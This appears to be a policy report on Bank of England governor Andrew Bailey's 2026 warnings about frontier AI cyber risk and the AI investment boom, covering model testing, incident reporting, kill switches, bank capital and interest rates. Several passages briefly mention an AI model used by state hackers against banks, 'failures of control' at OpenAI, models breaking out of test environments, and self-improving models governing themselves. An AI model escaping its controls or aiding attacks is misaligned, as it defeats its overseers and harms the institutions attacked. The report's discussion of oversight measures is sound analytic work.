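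If that gap holds, banks have about half a year from when a new hacking ability first appears to when criminals can download it. That is plenty of time to fix a flaw in a mobile app, but it may not be enough to rebuild an old payments system.

Attackers have already used less capable models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, and had got into a few of them. However, the group's aim was spying, and spies usually want their victims' systems to keep running.

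The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend Britain against cyber-attacks, had expected AI to make attacks more frequent and intense. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it also predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI and those that don't. This matters for banks because even a well-defended bank may depend on a supplier that has fallen behind.

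### Bailey's warnings from April to Zurich

Bailey reacted to Mythos within days, saying in New York on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). In July the Financial Policy Committee found that AI advances since December 2025 had increased the risks to financial stability, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. Bailey's letter to Hillier followed the same week and remains his most careful account, because it covers the models' limits as well as their abilities.

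Bailey took the warning to the G20 in a letter published on 31 August. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) calls cyber risk the "most immediate concern" about frontier AI. His previous two letters to the G20 focused on other subjects, such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

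Bailey wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports. Greater speed gives firms less time to fix a flaw before someone exploits it, and greater scale lets one group attack many firms at once. The economics may matter most. Criminals won't bother with an attack that costs £200,000 and brings in £50,000 on average, but if AI cuts the cost to £20,000, small firms that were never worth attacking become targets.

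He also criticised governments, including some he was writing to, saying that many countries "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the release of advanced models.

On 14 September Bailey told a City of London police dinner that the advances had been "one of those OMG moments". City AM put the phrase in its headline, but he was describing how he felt when he first heard about them, not responding to new evidence. His practical point was that the authorities needed more specialists.

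Bailey had told the G20 that frontier AI "may" alter cyber risk, but on 30 September he wrote more firmly, in an article for the Bank's website, that it "materially increases the scale and sophistication of cyber threats". On the same day the Financial Policy Committee said that linked weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to turn into losses. The committee was also considering the war in the Middle East, so its statement doesn't measure the risk from AI alone.

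The September article also discussed models that help to improve themselves. According to Ingham, Bailey wrote that without effective ways to intervene, this resembles "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". Bailey thought testing was the right place to start and that formal regulation might come later.

In Zurich he raised the cyber danger again and called for model testing, incident reporting and, if tests showed the need, more human intervention.

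### Testing models before and after release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, examines frontier models, can test them before release, and advises the Bank. If AISI finds that a new model is unusually good at breaking into systems, banks can prepare before criminals get hold of it. The model's developer could also delay the release or give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

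But AISI needs American companies to share their models, and in September it lost some of that access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

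The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but it exposed a serious weakness. A government is most likely to keep a model to itself when it thinks the model is dangerous, which is when other countries' banks most need a warning. Washington finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

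Tests before release can't catch everything, because people connect a model to new tools and use it in ways the testers didn't try, and its maker may keep updating it. Bailey therefore wants testing to continue after release, which would be a job for the AI companies and AISI. Banks would also need to test the model inside their own systems, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be risky when it has access to customer accounts.

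### Reporting incidents and following them up

Many AI risks become visible only after release, according to Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University. They recommend reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport. Doctors, for example, report unexpected side effects after a drug has passed its trials, and regulators look for patterns that no single doctor could see.

The European Union's AI code of practice comes close to what Bailey describes. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Follow-up reports matter because the first report often comes before anyone knows the cause.

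Near misses are worth reporting too. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* says a US bill called the FRONTIER Act would require a company to treat losing control of a model as a critical incident even if nobody was harmed. The post interprets this as covering any model that broke out of its test environment.

In Britain, the obvious arrangement would be for AI companies to report to AISI or the NCSC, which would investigate and then warn the Bank and the firms at risk. The warnings would have to be private at first, because publicizing a flaw before it is fixed would help criminals. Britain may not be ready for this yet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found in earlier work that the science department lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

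### When people can step in

*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) summed up Bailey's third request as a "kill switch". An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

Banks also need to be able to stop the AI agents they use. Having a person approve every step may not work, because agents act quickly and take many steps. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in the Bank's February discussions raised this doubt, and that several preferred more testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. A bank might, for example, make an agent stop automatically once it has moved £1 million in an hour, and let a person decide whether to restart it.

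Human intervention would do much more to prevent accidents than crimes. The OpenAI incidents were failures of control, and a reliable way to stop the model could have limited them. But a criminal using AI to attack a bank has no reason to stop it. Banks still depend on familiar defences against deliberate attacks: fixing flaws, spotting intruders and recovering quickly.

### Repairs that cause outages

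In his July letter, Bailey pointed out that AI could disrupt the financial system even if no criminal used it. If AI finds far more flaws in firms' software, firms have to change that software far more often, and every change could break something.

If one change in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that makes 100 changes a month will have about one outage a year. At 1,000 changes a month, it will have about one a month. The bank could test each change for longer, but the security flaw it is meant to fix would stay open in the meantime. If hundreds of firms install the same faulty repair from the same supplier, their systems could all fail at the same time.

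The outages of November 2026 make this warning look sensible. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft 365, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyber-attack or any link between the outages, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

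AI contributed indirectly to at least one of them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found.

The outages are therefore no evidence that AI-assisted attacks have begun to threaten banks. But they show how easily people could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, and customers might withdraw money before anyone had found the cause. It is reassuring that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had an outage in such a week without setting off a wider banking crisis.

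AI should also make software flaws easier to fix. A model that finds a flaw can often suggest a fix and help to test it. Bailey wrote that many firms already use AI to strengthen their defences, and over time this could leave banks safer than they were before Mythos. The danger is greatest while AI finds flaws faster than firms can safely fix them, and firms with old or complicated software will probably take longest to catch up.

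### Whether the Bank has the skills and powers

The Bank's own defences are hard for outsiders to judge. In July a writer in the Daily Mail called them unsophisticated. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, replied that this was "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", but gave few details, for security reasons. The Bank has also rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

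Breeden's admission of surprise is a better guide to the Bank's skills. Its staff didn't foresee how quickly AI would learn to hack, though many AI experts didn't either. The Bank relies on specialists elsewhere in government, which is sensible because its own model-testing laboratory would duplicate AISI's work. But this reliance also means the Bank gets less warning when AISI loses access to a model.

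| Body | Role in dealing with AI cyber risk |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and advises the Bank |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Provides intelligence on threats and coordinates the national response |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Supervise financial firms and check that they can cope with disruption |
| Treasury | Leads for the financial sector within government and decides which suppliers are critical |
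| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | Brings firms and authorities together; issued guidance on frontier AI in June 2026 |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Coordinates work among the G7, with the Bank and the US Treasury as joint chairs |
| Financial Stability Board | Has proposed twelve practices for the safe use of AI by financial firms |

The Bank's powers are strongest over the firms it supervises. It uses stress tests and penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in, to make banks prove they can cope with attacks. In May the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms how to prepare for frontier AI, but their statement added no requirements, according to AI Tech Connect.

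Bailey told Hillier that the Bank's cyber stress tests would probably need to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank is also considering whether the most important systems need stronger ways to recover. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on clean computers in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service, such as essential payments, while the main system is down. Both would be expensive to maintain and might go unused for years, so banks are unlikely to build enough of them without pressure from regulators.

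Parliament has also given regulators powers over technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. In July Bailey said he expected the first designations within days. He warned that other suppliers could be very important without meeting the threshold for designation.

The Bank has no comparable power over AI companies. It can't delay the release of a model or order a laboratory in California to report an incident.

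The Bank also doesn't supervise power stations or telephone networks, but even a well-defended bank can't take payments for long without electricity and telecoms. Bailey told Hillier that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should help to protect those industries if the government implements it well.

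## What can central banks do?

Central banks can do little to stop investors overpaying for AI shares, but they can limit the damage if prices fall. Well-funded banks and a reliable source of emergency cash help no matter what causes the trouble. Interest rates are a poor tool against a boom that is mostly American, and the Bank of England already needs them to deal with energy prices.

### Public warnings

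Warnings like Bailey's are easy to issue, and they reach banks as well as investors. When the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) calls share prices stretched, a risk manager at a bank has a better argument for lending less against those shares. Bank of England supervisors can also ask the bank what it has done in response.

Warnings rarely change prices, though. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists the Zurich lecture at 5.25 pm London time, when the New York market was still open, but share prices rose that day.

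Investors may also stop listening to a central bank that warns year after year, especially if prices keep rising, as they did after the FPC's warning of October 2025. A warning that they took too seriously could be worse, because it might start a panic.

Bailey's cautious wording avoids both problems, but it makes his warnings almost impossible to check afterwards. A better test is whether the Bank acts on them.

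### Stress scenarios

A system-wide exercise extends the Bank's usual tests of banks to insurers, pension schemes and funds. The Bank asks them all what they would do in a crisis and checks whether their plans are compatible. It published the results of its first such exercise in November 2024. About 50 firms described how they would respond to a sudden market shock, and Bank staff worked out the combined effect of those responses, then asked the firms again.

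The exercise showed that some funds were counting on banks to lend them more in a crisis than the banks intended to, which neither side could have discovered from its own records.

AI debt suits this method because it connects many kinds of lender. In October 2026, an AI shock was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. It is unclear whether the Bank has since chosen it.

The main drawback is that these exercises are slow. The first took nearly a year and a half, and AI-related borrowing has recently doubled in less time. The answers are also hypothetical, and the Bank can't make an American fund take part. Still, an AI scenario would cost little compared with the losses it might prevent. It would be most useful if it combined a fall in AI shares with high energy prices, which Britain already faces.

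### Bank capital

The FPC can also make banks keep a countercyclical buffer of extra shareholders' money, which they build up in normal times and can use in a crisis. The buffer is 2% of a bank's British loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. Financial News reported that the committee kept it at that level in autumn 2026, even though it thought linked shocks had become more likely.

A bank with £100 billion of these assets needs £2 billion for the buffer. If the FPC cuts the rate to zero in a recession, the bank can lose £2 billion without having to reduce its lending to rebuild the buffer. The committee cut the rate from 1% to zero in March 2020.

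Raising the buffer would be an odd response to the AI boom, because it applies only to lending in the UK. A loan to a data centre in Virginia is subject to the American buffer, which has long been zero. A higher British rate would make loans to British shops and housebuilders more expensive without affecting the Virginia loan. The Bank can instead demand more capital from individual banks that have lent heavily to AI companies, but it needs to know which ones they are.

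The FPC also has a benchmark for how much capital the whole banking system needs. In December 2025 it cut this from 14% to 13% of risk-adjusted assets, arguing that banks had become less risky and that regulators could measure their risks better. It kept the benchmark at 13% in November 2026 and planned to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News. It warned about AI debt at the same time.

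People who want lighter rules argue that capital is expensive and that cheaper lending would help Britain grow. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and lenders 4%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets that replaces £1 billion of shareholders' money with borrowing saves £60 million a year, or 0.06% of those assets.

If risk-adjusted lending is about as large as GDP and borrowers receive the whole saving, the economy gains 0.06% of GDP a year. If a banking crisis costs 20% of a year's GDP in total, lower capital is worth having unless it raises the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.3 percentage points, or about one extra crisis every 330 years. Nobody can measure such a small change, so both sides can defend their position with reasonable assumptions.

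Bailey thinks that memories of 2008 are fading and that this makes lighter rules sound safer than they are. In April he quoted the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that as a crisis recedes people naturally believe "that a new era has arrived". Someone had once suggested to Bailey that it was time to retire Minsky, and Bailey took this as an example of what Minsky described.

It is a good story but an unfair argument, because it treats any proposal for lower capital as a sign of forgetfulness. Bailey chairs the committee that cut the benchmark, and in July he was also open to simpler rules, according to *Bank of England governor opens door to 'simplifying' financial rulebook* (Hunt, 2026). Simpler rules needn't be weaker, though a bank that asks for them may be hoping they will be.

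The ECB took a firmer line in its November review, arguing that current risks make it important to preserve resilience. The British cut in bank capital requirements may prove sensible over ten years, but the timing is awkward because AI debt is growing. Bank lending was already growing strongly, so a shortage of capital doesn't seem to be limiting it.

### Emergency lending to markets

If funds rushed to sell gilts, the Bank could buy them, as it did in 2020 and 2022. The 2022 purchases stopped the panic, but they were awkward because the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) had voted only six days earlier to start selling gilts as part of its fight against inflation. The Bank had sold everything it bought in that rescue by mid-January 2023, so such help can be brief.

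Since January 2025 the Bank has also been able to open a facility that lends cash to pension schemes and insurers, with gilts as security. A scheme that needs £500 million by Friday can then borrow it instead of selling gilts into a falling market, and it repays the Bank with interest when the market calms down.

The facility would be less useful in an AI crash. Hedge funds can't borrow from it, although they might be the ones forced to sell. A private credit fund that mostly owns loans to data centres has no gilts to offer.

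High inflation makes rescues harder too. Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, said at an October panel that past trouble in funds came when interest rates were very low, Yicai reported. Buying bonds then both calmed markets and supported the economy. With inflation above target, he argued, central banks have to be more careful about handing out cash. The Bank of England expects inflation of around 5% by mid-2027, so large gilt purchases would seem to undo its own interest-rate rises, while a loan for a few weeks would be easier to justify.

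Rescues can also encourage the borrowing that makes them necessary. Knot said that hedge funds put up no margin in 50–70% of their government bond trades, so they can borrow the full price of the bonds. A fund that expects the central bank to step in has little reason to keep spare cash. Regulators could require funds to use some of their own money in every trade, but without international agreement the trades would move elsewhere.

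Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the same panel that the Fed gets the blame when something goes wrong but lacks the tools to prepare. Many American regulators share responsibility for funds, and the subject is politically sensitive. The Bank of England is unusual in setting interest rates, supervising banks and monitoring the whole financial system, which should help it act quickly.

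Emergency help also can't repair a government's finances. Thomas (2026), in *Central banks, bond markets and fiscal credibility*, argues that it only buys time. She quotes Pablo Hernández de Cos, who runs the Bank for International Settlements, warning that governments can lose room to borrow "well before any limit implied by long-run fundamentals is reached".

### Raising interest rates against a bubble

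Economists have argued since the 1990s over whether a central bank should raise interest rates to restrain a bubble or wait and cut them after it bursts. Alan Greenspan favoured waiting. He thought nobody could be sure of a bubble until it burst. He also thought a small rate rise wouldn't discourage investors who expected to double their money, and that a rise large enough to stop them would probably cause a recession.

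The dot-com boom supports part of his argument. The Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 5.75% between June 1999 and February 2000, but the Nasdaq still rose by almost 90% before it peaked in March. After the crash, the Fed under Alan Greenspan cut the rate to 1%. The recession was mild, but critics say cheap borrowing then fuelled the housing boom that ended in 2008. Investors may also take bigger risks if they think the central bank will always cut rates after a crash and never raise them to restrain a boom.

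In 2013 Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, made a good case for acting earlier. Regulators can restrain only the lenders they supervise, but interest rates affect nearly everyone who borrows. Monetary policy, he said, "gets in all of the cracks". This matters for AI because so much of its debt is in private funds and financing vehicles.

Sweden's experience shows the drawback of raising interest rates to curb borrowing. Its central bank raised its rate from 0.25% in mid-2010 to 2% a year later, partly because it was worried about household debt. Inflation then fell well below target, and by early 2015 the bank had cut the rate below zero.

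The case for raising interest rates to restrain AI share prices is especially weak in Britain. Bank Rate has almost no effect on Nvidia's share price or on dollar loans for data centres, but it strongly affects British mortgages. The Bank of England already expects average mortgage payments at the end of 2029 to be about £1,500 a year higher than before the war in the Middle East. Only the Fed could plausibly restrain this boom with interest rates, and doing so would risk American jobs.

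Waiting for a crash before responding has a drawback this time, because the Bank would find it harder to cut rates if inflation were near 5%. It would still have more room to cut than when the pandemic began, since Bank Rate is now 4%, compared with 0.75% then.

### How AI affects interest rates

AI could lower inflation and still leave interest rates higher for years.

AI lowers inflation if it helps people produce more, because firms can raise pay without raising prices. British firms report that pay is growing by about 3.9% a year. If output per worker grows by 1.5%, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2.4%. If AI raises that growth by 0.9 percentage points, as firms expect, the labour cost rises by only 1.5%. The benefit would be smaller if workers won higher pay in return.

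But the spending on AI comes before most of the extra output. Kohn said that AI had therefore added to inflationary pressure, and that this was one reason the Fed had moved towards higher rates. More expensive memory chips have a similar effect in Britain. If import prices keep rising quickly, the prices of British goods and services have to rise more slowly for inflation to average 2%.

A long boom may also raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps inflation steady. Companies want to borrow more for data centres, and people who expect to be richer save less, so keeping spending in line with what the economy can produce requires a higher interest rate.

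If the neutral rate rose from 3% to 3.5% while Bank Rate stayed at 4%, the gap between them would fall from one percentage point to half a point, and the Bank would be restraining spending only about half as much. If the MPC didn't notice the change, it would overestimate how much its policy was doing to reduce inflation. Nobody can observe the neutral rate directly, so the mistake could last for some time.

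### Warsh and the Monetary Policy Committee

Before he took over at the Fed, Kevin Warsh put most weight on AI's productivity gains. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that it would be "a significant disinflationary force". If he is right, a central bank that raises rates just because growth is strong could stop a boom that would have brought inflation down.

His view has a good precedent. From 1996 to 1998 Greenspan left interest rates almost unchanged despite strong growth, because he suspected that productivity was rising faster than the official figures showed. Unemployment and inflation both fell. But energy was getting cheaper then, and it is getting more expensive now. The dot-com bubble also grew during those years.

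Warsh's Fed raised its target range to 3.75–4% in September 2026 rather than rely on AI alone to bring inflation down. The ECB raised its main rate to 2.5% the same month.

The MPC followed in November by raising interest rates to 4%. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports that only three of the nine members had previously voted for a rise. This time eight voted for a quarter-point rise, and the ninth wanted half a point.

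Energy is the main reason British borrowers are paying more. Inflation was 3.5% in September, and household energy bills and motor fuel explained about 60% of the gap between that and the 2% target. AI played a small, indirect part by contributing to the growth that Bailey welcomed in Zurich. The committee said that stronger activity was "adding to the case for modestly tighter monetary policy".

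American and British interest rates are now almost the same, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon to count on AI. The MPC's caution makes more sense while inflation is rising, because productivity gains in 2029 won't offset energy bills in 2027. Warsh's view will look stronger if output per hour grows faster and labour costs grow more slowly. Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, told the October panel that AI had become the answer to every failed forecast and that central banks should be wary of relying on it.

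### Why stability decisions attract more lobbying

Bailey thinks the Bank is better protected when it sets interest rates than when it makes rules for banks. In April he set out the differences:

| | Interest rates | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One number, 2% inflation | No single number |
| Tools | One rate that affects the whole economy | Many rules, some aimed at individual firms |
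| Pressure from outside | Widespread but general debate | Direct lobbying by the firms affected |
| Need to change the law | Rare | More common, so the Bank has to work closely with government |

A capital rule might cost one bank £1 billion, so the bank has good reason to pay lobbyists to fight it. The rule would make millions of customers slightly safer, but few of them would write to their MP to support it. In September Bailey linked this problem to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied how small, well-organised groups get their way. According to EconoTimes, he said again in Zurich that financial stability decisions face louder lobbying and clearer interests than interest-rate decisions.

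The lobbying also grows in good years, when a crisis seems least likely and the rules seem most wasteful. But those are the years when banks need to build up their defences. Frenkel illustrated this with a story about a boss who finds firefighters playing cards and sacks them for doing nothing, and then a fire breaks out.

Bailey's argument is plausible, but he supports it mainly with his own experience, and he is hardly neutral about how much independence his institution should have. Interest rates can attract fierce pressure too. President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower rates from the Fed and tried to dismiss one of its governors. Bailey could reply that he was mainly describing pressure from firms rather than politicians.

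Bailey proposes giving the central bank's work on inflation and financial stability a single purpose, protecting the value of money. Low inflation protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in any other. He hopes a shared purpose would give stability decisions a firmer foundation, since he considers their present independence "not robust enough".

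The AI boom is a hard case for this idea. Shares and private loans aren't money, and people who invest in them should expect occasional losses. Bailey answers that funds depend on banks for cash, so trouble can spread between them. That covers a fund that damages a bank, but it's less clear whether it covers a fund that stops lending to a healthy care-home company. Bailey admitted that it was "a genuinely open question" whether a central bank's objective is only about money.

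### OMFIF's reply and the objection to unelected judges

OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, by the economist Biagio Bossone, supports Bailey but looks for a deeper justification. Bossone argues that central bank money isn't really a debt, because the central bank doesn't have to redeem it for anything else. He compares it to the central bank's equity and calls it a public asset on which all other money depends. Looking after banks and payments would then be part of the central bank's main job, and a rescue would no longer seem like an exception.

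Bossone neatly explains why a central bank should care about financial stability. But the explanation doesn't help anyone choose between a capital benchmark of 13% and one of 14%, because a bank lobbying for the lower figure could agree with all of it.

A more basic objection is that unelected officials shouldn't judge technology or share prices at all. Investors, unlike Bank staff, lose their own money if they misjudge AI. The Bank was also surprised by how quickly AI learned to hack. If its rules discouraged lending to AI companies, it would influence which industries grow, and many voters would expect politicians to make that choice.

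Bailey answered a broader version of this objection in September. Parliament sets the Bank's objectives and powers and can change both, and MPs question him about how he uses those powers. He noted that some critics think central banks are too close to finance, while financial firms complain that the rules are too strict. He conceded that criticism from both sides doesn't prove the Bank right.

If ministers set capital rules, they may be tempted to relax them, because extra lending helps growth before an election and any crisis may come under their successors. That is a good reason to leave the rules to an independent body.

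The Bank of England can test whether British banks would survive a halving of Nvidia's share price without knowing what Nvidia is worth. It publishes the results of its tests, so MPs can examine them. There is a weaker case for a governor giving opinions on which companies will win. MPs have no similar way to check whether investors are pricing too many AI companies as winners, and Bailey has no special expertise in that question.
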